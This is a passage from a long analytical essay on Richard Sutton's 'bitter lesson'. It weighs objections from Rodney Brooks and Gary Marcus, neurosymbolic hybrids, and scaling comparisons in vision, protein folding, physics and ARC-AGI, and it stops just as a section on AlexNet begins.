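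If Sutton is right, the necessity claim gains some support, because programs that depend on human knowledge stop improving until researchers turn to methods that can use faster machines. But he doesn't argue that a better method could never do the same work on a slower machine. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 while playing on 4 of Google's neural-network chips, compared with AlphaGo Lee's 48.

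Sutton's argument gives more support to the sufficiency claim, because people have far less to discover if they only need to invent ways to search and learn, and can leave the machine to work out the contents of a mind. But Sutton writes that in speech recognition, computation became available "and a means was found" to use it well. Finding a means may require invention, and he doesn't say how long that might take. Go programs needed both Monte Carlo tree search and deep networks before more computation could produce a win against a professional. The win came when people still thought it was at least ten years away.

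The essay alone does not support the dating claim. Nielsen points out that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. Sutton expects much more computation to become available in slightly longer than a typical research project, but finding a use for it may take far longer. He writes that Go followed the same pattern as chess 20 years later.

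## The objections of Brooks and Marcus

In his history of AI, Sutton counts only one kind of human contribution, the knowledge of a task that people write into a program. Brooks wanted to count everything a result costs, including the chips and electricity. Marcus is less concerned with cost. He thinks reliable reasoning needs parts that bigger networks won't supply.

### Brooks's total cost

Brooks made six points, starting with image labelling, which was then deep learning's most celebrated success. The networks relied on convolution, which builds in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. He thought it would be "pedantic to the extreme" to make the networks learn this, and that doing so would take many orders of magnitude more computation. Later vision networks worked without convolution but needed more images, so the assumption wasn't essential, but it saved data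 and computation and still helps anyone who has few images.

Brooks next objected that vision networks lacked colour constancy, the ability that lets people see a stop sign as red at both noon and dusk, although the light reaching their eyes is quite different. He blamed this for a well-known mistake in which a network took a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A developer could respond with a much larger training set, but people would have to assemble and label it, which Brooks considered "just as much building knowledge in" as programming the ability directly.

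Language models weakened the objection about labels, because they are pretrained on ordinary text that people mostly wrote for other reasons. But developers still pay people to write examples, rate answers and build practice tasks for later training. The mistakes continued for some time. In his 2022 Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus described a self-driving Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road, so the driver had to take over.

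Brooks also wrote that most learning problems needed a person to design a specific network and training procedure. This objection has held up worst, because developers now use the transformer, a network design from 2017, for text, images, sound and much else with fairly small changes. Training still takes a great deal of skill.

His claim that people need far fewer examples than machines was better supported. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, published in Transformer, compares a learner driver in Florida, who needs 50 supervised hours, with Waymo's driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the learner covers 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had over 130,000 times as much practice on real roads alone. The comparison is a little unfair because the learner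 has already spent years seeing and moving about, but the gap is still enormous.

Brooks wrote that only very large companies could pay for so much training, and called this unsustainable. He was right about who could pay, but companies have kept paying, and the largest training runs of 2025 used perhaps a hundred times the compute of those of 2022. So far, investors have been willing to fund more compute to make up for poor learning efficiency.

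Brooks reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip going from one year to twenty. At that rate, a tenfold improvement would take 66 years instead of the five that Moravec assumed, which would make the dating claim useless. Developers avoided much of this problem by using chips specialised for neural networks and by buying many more of them. Energy limits are harder to avoid on a robot. Brooks put the power consumption of a self-driving car's computers at about 2,500 watts, which is 125 times that of a human brain and more than a small robot can supply.

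His last point was that specialised chips for running trained networks would suit only one network structure, so each new problem would need new hardware. That hasn't happened on the scale he feared, partly because people now use the same design for so many problems. Nearly all neural networks also spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, so a chip that does this well is useful for many of them. Researchers may still neglect a good design because it runs badly on the chips they have.

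The best reply to Brooks is that people can reuse some kinds of ingenuity. Suppose a specialised program takes ten years of skilled work per task, while a general method takes 500 years of work once and then one year per task. For a single task, the general method takes 501 years of work instead of ten, but with 56 or more tasks it takes less work in total. In 2019, when developers often designed a network for each problem, it was reasonable to compare the work one problem at a time. This became less reasonable once they could use the same design, and often the same trained model, for thousands of tasks.

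A commenter on Brooks's post wrote that useful built-in knowledge should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Convolution does this fairly well, while a hand-written rule about rooks and pawns does it only for chess. This contrast supports Sutton's claim about which kind of human contribution lasts, but it doesn't refute Brooks, who never said the contribution had to be specific to one task. His complaint was about the total amount of human work, and Sutton's defenders don't answer it by pointing out that the work was general.

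The important distinction for the sufficiency claim is between work a company can hire people to do and ideas it has to wait for. A company with enough money can have more people labelling images or designing chips by next month, but it can't reliably buy the invention of the next transformer. Most of the effort on Brooks's list is work that money can buy, so it makes progress more expensive without necessarily making it much slower.

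### Why Marcus wants symbols

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, described an experiment he ran in 1997 that shows what he thinks is missing. He trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, with one unit each for the eights, fours, twos and ones. He trained the networks only on even numbers. They learned to copy those and some even numbers they hadn't seen, but failed on every odd number. When he gave them 15, they returned 14.

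The network makes this mistake because the ones unit is off in every even number, so it learned to keep the corresponding output unit off. A person who saw 2 become 2 and 12 become 12 would probably guess that 15 becomes 15, because people can learn a rule about *any* number. Marcus calls such a rule an operation over a variable. The equation *y* = 3*x* + 2, for example, gives the right result for any value of *x*, even one nobody has tried before. Programs in symbolic AI, the older tradition of McCarthy and others, manipulate symbols by explicit rules of this kind.

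Adding more units or layers didn't help, so a shortage of computing power didn't cause this failure. Adding odd numbers to the training set might have helped, and language-model developers have in effect used that remedy by training on so much text that fewer questions fall outside it. Marcus granted in the same paper that with infinite data and infinite computation "there might be little need for any other technique". So he disagrees with the hardware-first view partly because he thinks the world contains too many unusual situations for any real training set to cover.

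In his other 2018 paper, Marcus treated a mind as the result of four things:

cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing information, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. A blank slate would have no *r* or *k* and only a minimal *a*, such as a rule for adjusting weights. Mathematical results show that *a* and *r* can't be zero in any system that learns, because every learner needs some way to generalise. The practical question is therefore how much to build in.

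Marcus proposed ten candidates for what might be innate in an AI, including representations of objects, causality, operations over variables, a sense that things persist through space and time, and the distinction between an individual and its kind. He based some on research with infants, who seem to track objects and pick up abstract rules very early. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, debated him in 2017 and said that none of the ten needed to be innate. Marcus later decided that his list was too short because it left out time.

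Some people reply that evolution is also a kind of learning. Marcus calls this one of the weakest replies he has heard, because it stretches the word "learning" to cover both sides of the debate. The reply is stronger as an argument about computing power. If evolution found the innate parts by trial and error, engineers might find them through a compute-heavy automated search instead of working them out themselves, though nobody knows how much compute the search would take.

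### AlphaGo as evidence for both sides

Marcus called AlphaGo Zero a "deeply structured hybrid" of deep learning and traditional symbolic methods, because its programmers had built in the tree search. They had also let it use rotations and reflections of the board for Go but not for chess, where rotating the board changes the game, a choice that required knowledge of both games.

Marcus contrasted AlphaGo with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which received the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. The Atari system had no rules, no game-specific description, no extra examples from symmetry and no tree search. Marcus inferred that AlphaGo played Go so well partly because it had more innate structure. He also suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go, failed, and not reported it, but his only evidence was that the attempt would have been easy.

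Marcus expected that a single system for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than the separate systems for each. In 2019 DeepMind introduced MuZero, which matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a new record on the Atari games. MuZero searched using a learned model of each game instead of rules written in by its designers. His guess about the extra machinery was therefore wrong, at least for these games, although MuZero still used the tree search that he had considered essential.

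Sutton and Marcus can both cite these programs as support for their views because Sutton counts tree search as a general method, while Marcus counts a search tree as a symbolic structure that people built in. No result in Go can settle which description is better. The concepts of objects and causality would make a better test, because Sutton thinks machines should discover them and Marcus thinks people should probably supply them.

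Marcus admitted in 2018 that his positive case was weaker than his criticism, because nobody had systematically tested which innate knowledge helps across many kinds of task. Some results on narrow tasks have been encouraging. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combined a network that recognises objects with a symbolic program that answers questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports her saying that a network alone needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her hybrid needs a tenth as many and still reaches 92% with 7,000. Sutton could accept these results as another short-term gain, since the designers knew in advance which relations the questions would be about.

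### Scaling and reliable reasoning

Marcus wrote in early 2018 that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". In the Nautilus essay four years later he criticized something more specific, the scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data or its training compute. He objected that they predict error in guessing words, which isn't the same as failing to understand. He also pointed out that they are observed regularities and might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had. Both objections are sound, but we can't predict from either when the improvement will stop.

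Marcus drew his evidence from the models of the time. When he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice, it wrote that the person drank the mixture and died. Research at DeepMind and elsewhere had found that even larger models improved less on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense than on other measures. Marcus concluded that deep learning might already be reaching the limits of scaling.

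He also cited a 2021 competition to write programs that play NetHack, a computer game set in a dungeon that is different each time. An entry that used only symbolic methods beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one. Marcus suspected that it won because players can't rely on memorised sequences of moves and have to reason about objects and what they do. That may be right, but Sutton expects human knowledge to help at first, so a single win is weak evidence against his view.

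The 2022 warning was wrong about timing. GPT-4 appeared a year later and was much better than GPT-3 at the kinds of reasoning Marcus had tested. He conceded part of this in *How to Rethink A.I.*, a 2025 essay for The New York Times, writing that "Scaling worked for a while" and that earlier generations of GPT models had been impressive advances. Most of those generations came after he first warned of a wall. By 2025 his main example of diminishing returns was xAI's Grok 4, which had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 and, in his judgement, was only moderately better.

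In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said the 2022 essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The essay did argue that, but better models can't refute the claim unless they reach AGI. It is also much harder to test than the suggestion that scaling had nearly run out in 2022.

There is now good evidence against pessimism about what these models can do at their best. In March 2026 Willison (2026) quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had worked for several weeks on an open problem and then learned that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it. Knuth said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. Marcus's complaint is mostly about reliability, though, and a model that can solve a research problem can still make silly mistakes. The Transformer article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working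 soon, but reports that leading models are often unreliable on long, multi-step tasks.

Marcus has also cited the heads of AI companies in support of his view. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he quoted OpenAI's chief executive as betting that there is another architecture to find that would improve on transformers as much as they improved on LSTMs, the recurrent networks they replaced. Marcus read this as a retreat. Altman's remark does count against the sufficiency claim if human-level AI needs such a discovery. But Altman didn't say that scaling had stopped working, and a new general architecture would be a better way to use computation, which is what Sutton recommends looking for. Such an architecture wouldn't necessarily contain any of the symbolic machinery that Marcus wants.

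### Are models with code tools hybrids?

In July 2025 Marcus argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that his opponents had proved him right by accident. His argument depends on a feature that OpenAI introduced in 2023 as Code Interpreter. When a question calls for exact work, the language model writes a short Python program, an ordinary computer runs it, and the output goes back to the model as text. Python follows explicit rules, so Marcus calls the combination neurosymbolic, meaning part neural network and part symbolic system. François Chollet, a prominent machine-learning researcher, agrees and says that the definition is universally accepted.

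The tools do help. Marcus found that without code ChatGPT filled a crossword grid with non-words such as "RCRCT", while OpenAI's o3 could write code that produced a correct grid. A better-known example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Researchers at Apple asked models to solve it without code, and they failed with eight discs. The shortest solution for eight discs takes 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves, and one wrong move spoils it. A program of a few lines can list the moves for any number of discs, and another group got much better results by letting models write one.

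Marcus gives most weight to Grok 4's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. Scientific American reported that the model scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them. Marcus calls the graph of these results one of the most vindicating things he has ever seen. But the tools included web search as well as code, and looking up a fact isn't symbolic reasoning. The published scores don't show how much of the 13-point gain came from each. A version that ran several copies of the model together reached 44.4%, and at least part of the further gain came from using more compute.

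Marcus also wrote that developers are "innately building in that capacity, rather than learning it", which is only half true. Engineers build the interpreter and connect it to the model. But when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model how and when to use tools. In classical symbolic AI, a person would have worked out the rules for the Tower of Hanoi and typed them in. Here the model writes the solution itself, in a general-purpose programming language that contains nothing about the puzzle.

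So Marcus is right that the whole system is no longer a pure neural network. This counts against Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2018 dismissed hybrids and said all recent progress had come from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside". It counts much less against Sutton, who objects to building in human knowledge of a task. Marcus's earlier position also went further, since he wanted variables, structured representations and some knowledge of the world built into the system from the start. The fact that a network can learn to write Python doesn't show that it needed these built in.

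Marcus stretched the term further in April 2026, when he discussed leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (large language model). He singled out a component of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, much of it a huge set of if-then conditions, and wrote that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." These conditions are a better example of symbolic AI than the Python interpreter, since somebody specified what the program should do in each case. But Marcus doesn't report the two comparisons needed to show that they explain the improvement, which are running an older model with the same surrounding code and running the same model with simpler code.

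Almost any product based on a language model contains some ordinary code. If that is enough to make a product neurosymbolic, the label covers nearly all of them, and their success is weak evidence for neurosymbolic AI in particular. Scientific American calls the definition blurry, and Marcus speaks there of a "very large universe" of possible systems. In the same article, Sutton says that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". The important word is "manually", because a model that writes its own programs is symbolic in Marcus's sense without being manually crafted in Sutton's, and could satisfy both men.

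A robotics experiment at Tufts University is closer to what Marcus originally had in mind. Marcus describes it in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. The researchers compared models that turn images and instructions directly into robot movements with a hybrid that used a network for recognition and a symbolic planner to choose the moves. On a Tower of Hanoi task with three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best of the other models 34%. With four blocks, which the systems hadn't seen before, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the others always failed. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy, which Brooks would welcome. Marcus acknowledges that it was purpose-built. Sutton would predict an early lead for such a system, but it is an open question whether the hybrid would keep that lead against much larger general models.

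### Forecasts and recommendations

Some of Marcus's forecasts were easy to check. In 2018 he listed questions that anyone can answer without special training, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or the pin. He thought deep learning had little to offer on such problems and that they called for "entirely different sorts of tools". Ordinary chatbots now answer them easily, without their developers having had to write down the everyday facts involved.

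Marcus did better with a warning in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He argued that networks without database-like records to distinguish individuals from their kinds would overgeneralise, attributing to one thing what is true of similar things. He regards hallucinations, the false statements that language models invent, as an example. They were still common in 2025, after enormous increases in scale. That fits his explanation but doesn't confirm it, since a system trained to produce plausible text might invent things for other reasons.

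These successes and failures settle so little partly because the two sides want different things from a test. In *The Wrong Classroom*, a reply to both Sutton and Brooks, Bailey (2019) pointed out that researchers chose chess because they believed a machine would have to play as people do to win. When a machine won by other means, one side counted it as a success, while the other decided that chess had been a bad test. The two sides could disagree about the carrot question in the same way. Marcus can accept that models answer it and still deny that they understand carrots, but he then needs to propose another test that the models could fail.

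Marcus's recommendations could be good advice even if scaling goes further than he expected. In *The Next Decade in AI* he proposed first combining neural networks with symbols, then adding large stores of knowledge, better reasoning and internal models of the world. He says that the first part has happened and the other three will follow. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its members in 2025, the vast majority doubted that neural networks alone would reach human-level intelligence, and most thought that a lot of symbolic AI would be needed.

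Hand-written knowledge has a discouraging record, however. The Cyc project has been writing down common sense since 1984 and now has more than 25 million statements, one of which is that people love their children. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist who is happy to use symbols where they work, told Scientific American that turning common sense into mathematics is "almost surely a bad idea", because everyday rules have so many exceptions. Marcus defends the older programs on the grounds that they came from a time with vastly less data and computing power. This is a hardware-first argument for symbolic AI, and it is fair to ask for results from symbolic programs on faster machines before accepting it.

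Brooks's advice to put human knowledge wherever it lowers the total cost is sensible but gives a forecaster little to check. His dated predictions, which he published on 1 January 2018 and has scored every New Year since, are easier to check. He predicted that a widely recognised "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In January 2024 he counted large language models as fulfilling this prediction, although a year earlier he had thought the next big thing might be neurosymbolic AI. He got the date right, but large language models are deep learning on a larger scale rather than something beyond it.

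## Whether the bitter lesson could be proved wrong

When a hybrid beats a general network, Sutton can say that the lead is temporary and that more computation will reverse it. If he could say that of every such result, nothing could count against the bitter lesson, and it would tell us little about whether hardware sets the pace of AI. So it's worth checking where the thesis is loose enough to allow this reply, and whether a stricter version fits the comparisons researchers have run since 2019.

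### Where the thesis stretches

Sutton says that general methods win "ultimately" and "in the long run", but he gives no deadline. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, takes this further, proposing that whenever AI can't do something, the only reason is that the lesson hasn't extended that far yet. The author admits to exaggerating slightly, but on this reading no failure could count against the lesson, even though successes count for it.

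The word "general" is also flexible. Hill (2024), in *The Bittersweet Lesson*, points out that any network whose units aren't all connected to one another has some inductive bias, so generality is a matter of degree. It can also vary between the parts of one system. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a transformer, the design that developers use for almost everything. Yet *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) observes that DeepMind trained it for one prediction problem. An admirer of Sutton could credit its success to the general design while a critic credits the biology that its designers put in, and either can always be right if they choose the label after seeing the result.

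Sutton also chose his cases from fields where general methods had already won. Nielsen mentions some that Sutton left out. People build operating systems and pocket calculators with classic symbolic techniques, and in factoring large numbers, human insight has contributed far more than faster chips. One could object that none of this is AI, but Nielsen replies that this objection defines AI as whatever symbolic methods do badly. Sutton limited his claim to AI research, so factoring doesn't refute it, but the worry about selection applies within AI too. A fairer test would take a list of open AI problems drawn up in, say, 1990, and record how researchers eventually solved each one.

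### A version that could fail

Testing the bitter lesson requires two methods for the same task and agreement beforehand on which is more general. Researchers then train both with increasing amounts of compute and plot their errors. Sutton's thesis implies that the less general, knowledge-based method leads at first and the general one overtakes it. If the knowledge-based method keeps or widens its lead, the result counts against his thesis.

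How soon the curves should cross depends on their slopes. Suppose that each method's error *E* falls with compute *C* as

*E* = *a* ÷ *C*ᵇ

where *a* is the error at the smallest budget tested, *C* counts multiples of that budget, and *b* sets how fast the error falls. Built-in knowledge lowers *a*. Sutton needs the general method to have the larger *b*. If the general method starts with *r* times the error of its rival, and its *b* is larger by *d*, it catches up when

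*C* = *r*^(1/*d*)

If the general method starts with twice the error and the two values of *b* are 0.10 and 0.05, it catches up after a 2²⁰-fold (about a millionfold) increase in compute. At Moravec's rate of tenfold every five years, that takes 30 years. If the values are 0.06 and 0.05, the required increase is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which takes 150 years. Bigger budgets would shorten both waits, but whether "ultimately" falls within anyone's career still depends on a difference in slope that experimenters could barely measure.

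A defender can always say that the general method needs ten times more compute, so the claim also needs a limit, such as the compute that laboratories expect to have in ten years. The general method and the one with built-in knowledge need access to the same data, because built-in knowledge often makes up for a shortage of examples, and extra compute may not help a general method that has run out of them.

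### Images

The vision transformer was close to the test Sutton would have designed. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020) cut each picture into small squares and gave them to a transformer, which lets any square use information from any other. The network had to learn from data that neighbouring squares matter most, an assumption that convolutional networks build in.

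Large vision transformers did worse than convolutional networks when pretrained on 1.3 million images, but better when pretrained on about 300 million. The best one labelled 88.55% of the pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard test, compared with 87.5% for a large convolutional network that had taken about four times as much chip time to train. A hybrid, with convolutional layers feeding a transformer, did slightly better than a pure transformer when training compute was small, but the advantage vanished in larger models. Nottingham, in *The Bitter Lesson Six Years On*, takes the result as proof that scale can supply what designers used to build in.

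Three years later, in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith and colleagues (2023) gave a newer convolutional design the same advantages. They pretrained it on about four billion labelled images, with compute budgets from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's chips, and its error fell steadily as the budget grew. After further training on ImageNet, it matched the published scores of vision transformers with similar budgets, and the best version reached 90.4% accuracy. Much of the transformer's lead in 2020 may therefore have come from comparing it with an older convolutional design.

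The result in vision is therefore a tie. The general method caught up, as Sutton expects, but the networks with the built-in assumption still matched it at a budget 275 times the smallest. The comparison is imperfect because Smith and colleagues took the transformers' scores from other papers instead of training both kinds side by side. Accuracy also doesn't measure the benefit of reusing the more general design for other kinds of data.

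### Proteins

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, had little data to learn from, roughly 170,000 known structures. Keivan (2026) lists the assumptions its designers built in. The network predicts the relative positions and rotations of a protein's parts. Its updates encourage the triangle inequality, which implies that two parts close to a third can't be far from each other. A penalty discourages overlapping atoms, and a final step adjusts the structure to lower its physical energy. Keivan argues that small datasets make such specialised assumptions necessary, and asks whether the solution is to build bigger datasets.

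AlphaFold 3 dropped part of this structure. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson et al., 2024) describes replacing the stage that tracked positions and rotations with a diffusion model, which starts from randomly placed atoms and removes the randomness step by step. The earlier design guaranteed that turning a molecule wouldn't change its predicted shape, whereas AlphaFold 3 had to learn this from randomly turned and shifted training examples. It was more accurate than its predecessor at predicting how proteins fit together, and it could handle DNA, RNA and small molecules.

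Supporters of the bitter lesson can fairly count this as evidence for their view, but the designers kept the triangle updates. The new model also made some mistakes that built-in chemistry could prevent. On one benchmark, 4.4% of its predictions got the handedness of a molecule wrong, like predicting a left glove instead of a right one. Because DeepMind changed many things at once and didn't publish how each design's performance changes with compute, we can't tell how much the simpler geometry contributed.

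In May 2026 Latent Space's *ESM* announced that the bitter lesson was "coming for proteins". It was discussing ESMFold2, a system for predicting protein shapes from the non-profit research organisation Biohub. Its developers first train a language model on billions of protein sequences, hiding some of the amino acids and having the model guess them. Sequences are far more plentiful than measured structures, so this is one answer to Keivan's question. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that each tenfold increase in the compute used for the language model improves the quality of the predicted shapes by about the same amount. ESMFold2 passed a standard of accuracy on about 50% of antibodies bound to their targets, which are medically important and hard to predict. Outside scientists told Scientific American that they were impressed, though competing models are also improving very quickly.

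The rising curve shows that the method uses compute well, but the test needs a second curve for comparison. ESMFold2 keeps a specialised 48-layer folding stage, derived from AlphaFold 3, which works on pairs of positions in the protein. A stronger test would be to compare ESMFold2 with a version that replaces this stage with a plain transformer, and check whether the gap closes as both versions get more compute.

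### Exact symmetries

Physics is a harder case for Sutton, because researchers can state the knowledge exactly and simulate as much data as they want. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of transformers to predict how rigid objects move when they interact. One kind was built to be equivariant, meaning that if you rotate the whole scene, the prediction rotates with it, while the other had to learn this.

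The equivariant model needed less data, but the ordinary one could close that gap by training long enough on rotated copies of the training data. However, the equivariant model made smaller errors at every compute budget tested.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found stronger evidence against Sutton's view, using networks that predict the forces between atoms. The equivariant designs, which have symmetry built in, had lower errors, which also fell more steeply with scale, so their lead grew. The errors fell more steeply still in designs with richer representations of the symmetry. Built-in knowledge therefore raised *b* in the formula above.

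This outcome should count against the thesis, and it concerns symmetries, which Sutton specifically warned against building in. He could answer that both experiments were small by the standards of commercial AI, and that the trends could change at larger scales. That's possible, but he would need to say at what scale he expects the curves to cross. The results don't undermine his account of chess or speech, where experts wrote down rules of thumb that were only roughly true. The laws of physics, however, are the same whichever way a molecule faces, and a network that uses compute to discover this is only learning what its designers already knew.

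### A very small model on ARC-AGI

Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, October 2025) presented a network with only 7 million parameters that scored about 45% on the first set of puzzles and 8% on the harder second set. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model, scored 37% and 5%.

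The small network contains no written rules for solving puzzles, although many people took its result as a defeat for scaling. It repeatedly applies the same two layers to revise its answer, which is a general way to use more computation on a problem without adding parameters. The human knowledge is mostly in the training data, which includes recoloured, rotated and reflected copies of each puzzle. From these, the network learns that such changes usually leave the rule intact.

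The small network beat Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the best general models of the time. xAI's Grok 4, released three months earlier, had scored about 67% on the first set and 16% on the second. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 90% on the first set and over half on the second. So these results don't show a specialised design beating scale, but they don't confirm Sutton's thesis either, because the large models cost far more to train and nobody has trained the small design at a similar scale.

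### Sutton on language models

Language models are the most important case, and Sutton disagrees with many of his admirers about what they show. The Algorithmic Bridge counts every neural network as an example of the bitter lesson, and language models as particularly large ones. That view is understandable, because language models replaced systems full of hand-written grammar and kept improving as developers added compute.

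Sutton is much less impressed by language models. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he agreed that they are a way of using massive computation, but added that they're "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". They learn what a person would say next, whereas he wants a machine that acts and learns from the result. He expects such systems to overtake language models, which he said would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

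He had developed the alternative earlier that year with David Silver in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that useful human data was running out in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that agents should generate their own by acting over long periods, with rewards from the world rather than from a human judge. One of their examples was AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and then produced about 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

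AlphaProof is an awkward example for Sutton because it began with human knowledge and then learned from experience, which is what Patel proposed for language models. Sutton granted in the interview that such a start isn't harmful in principle, but said it has always turned out badly in practice because people get locked into relying on human knowledge. In a later essay, Patel replied that imitation and reinforcement learning are complementary and that the line between them is blurred. The researcher Andrej Karpathy also defends starting from human text. The Next Web reports in *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is 'a big mistake'* that he thinks of language models as ghosts distilled from human writing, unlike animals that grow up through experience, but considers tuning them a legitimate path.

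In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers (2026) doubts that language allows the kind of solution Sutton wants. A Go program can generate new games itself, and the rules determine who won. A language model can generate more examples of what a summary looks like, but it can't supply the facts in the summary, which have to keep coming from people. Such a model is meant largely to represent human knowledge, so it unavoidably depends on that knowledge to some extent. Similarly, Keivan argues that text is such good training material because it already encodes what people have understood about causes. Both arguments support Sutton's description of language models. Rogers's also suggests that his remedy may not work for the parts of language that record facts about people and their history, because an agent can't rediscover those facts by trial and error.

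Sutton's opinion of the current approach has not softened since. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of a talk he gave that summer, said that the AI industry had largely "lost its way". In July 2026 he founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. The Decoder's report on the founding quotes him calling today's deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". The company aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. In a podcast about the company, summarised in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed called synthetic data, the examples that developers generate when human text runs short, "a big mistake". They think the world is so much more complex than any simulator that an agent must keep correcting its knowledge.

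In his proposed design, OaK (options and knowledge), the agent sets itself subproblems, learns a skill for solving each one, and plans with those skills instead of single small actions. According to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026), a Chinese-language report on his talk in Shanghai that July, he repeated the bitter lesson and said that an agent should discover the details of its particular world for itself, even three-dimensional space and the laws of physics. He also admitted that nobody can build OaK yet, and thought that human-level AI might take another five, ten or even twenty years.

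If language models go on improving, many people will say that the bitter lesson predicted it. If agents that learn from experience replace them, Sutton will say the same. Both could be right, because "general" only has a clear meaning when you compare two methods. Language models are more general than the hand-written grammars they beat, but they rely more on human knowledge than an agent that learns everything by acting. We have results for only one side of that second comparison, since no agent trained purely on its own experience yet does the work that people use language models for. Sutton's forecast could fail, and we can't judge how likely it is to come true from his essay's earlier successes.

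In this dispute, Sutton also departs from the hardware-first view that people often attribute to him. He told IBM, in *O homem que ensinou a IA a aprender*, that more computation helps but isn't the central ingredient of intelligence. He thinks the field needs fundamentally new ideas, so he doesn't accept that more computation is enough with the methods we have. On this point he is closer to McCarthy than to Moravec, although he wants the new ideas to be about learning, while McCarthy favored programs that reason with explicit knowledge.

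### Law or advice

Sutton now treats the bitter lesson as an observation about the past rather than a law. When Patel asked whether it would still apply once AI systems did the research, Sutton said it described one period of 70 years and needn't hold for the next 70. He also accepted Patel's milder summary, that careful human tuning works but grows much more slowly than the supply of compute.

Nielsen similarly treats the lesson as a heuristic to keep in mind while testing each case. In *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, the economist Joy Buchanan (2026) treats it mainly as a lesson in intellectual humility. She adds that no known law of nature requires AI to keep improving.

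The evidence supports the bitter lesson better as advice than as a law. Anyone who treats it as a law has to explain away the symmetry results, but advice can have exceptions, and these follow a pattern that researchers can use. Built-in knowledge has held up where it is exact, and it has been most useful where data are scarce. General methods have done best where examples were plentiful and people could describe their own skill only roughly. This pattern is close to Rezende's suggestion about where the lesson applies.

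Advice can still be bad, but checking it takes a different kind of evidence. We would need to know how often researchers who chose general methods succeeded, including those whose projects failed. Nobody seems to have counted. We would also need to know how long success took, because the lesson, as advice, only recommends a direction for research. If it were a law that specified how much compute general methods need to overtake methods built on human knowledge, a forecaster could combine it with the growth of compute to predict when that would happen for each task.

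AlphaFold shows that following Sutton's advice too early could have delayed progress. The geometry built into the 2020 version gave biologists accurate protein structures about four years before DeepMind dropped part of it. Sutton warns that built-in knowledge eventually inhibits progress, but this geometry also helped the more general model that came next. AlphaFold 3 tended to predict neat, false shapes for the loose, disordered stretches of a protein, and DeepMind reduced the problem by adding predictions from a version of AlphaFold 2 to the new model's training data.

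## How performance followed computing power from 2012 to 2024

In 2012 a neural network won a major computer-vision contest by a wide margin after training on graphics cards made for video games. By 2023 OpenAI could use training runs ten thousand times smaller to predict how well a new language model would guess text.

### AlexNet

Programs in the ImageNet contest sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as right if the correct category was among the program's five best guesses. The 2012 winner was wrong on 15.3% of the test pictures and the runner-up on 26.2%. In 2011, the best error rate had improved by only two or three percentage points.

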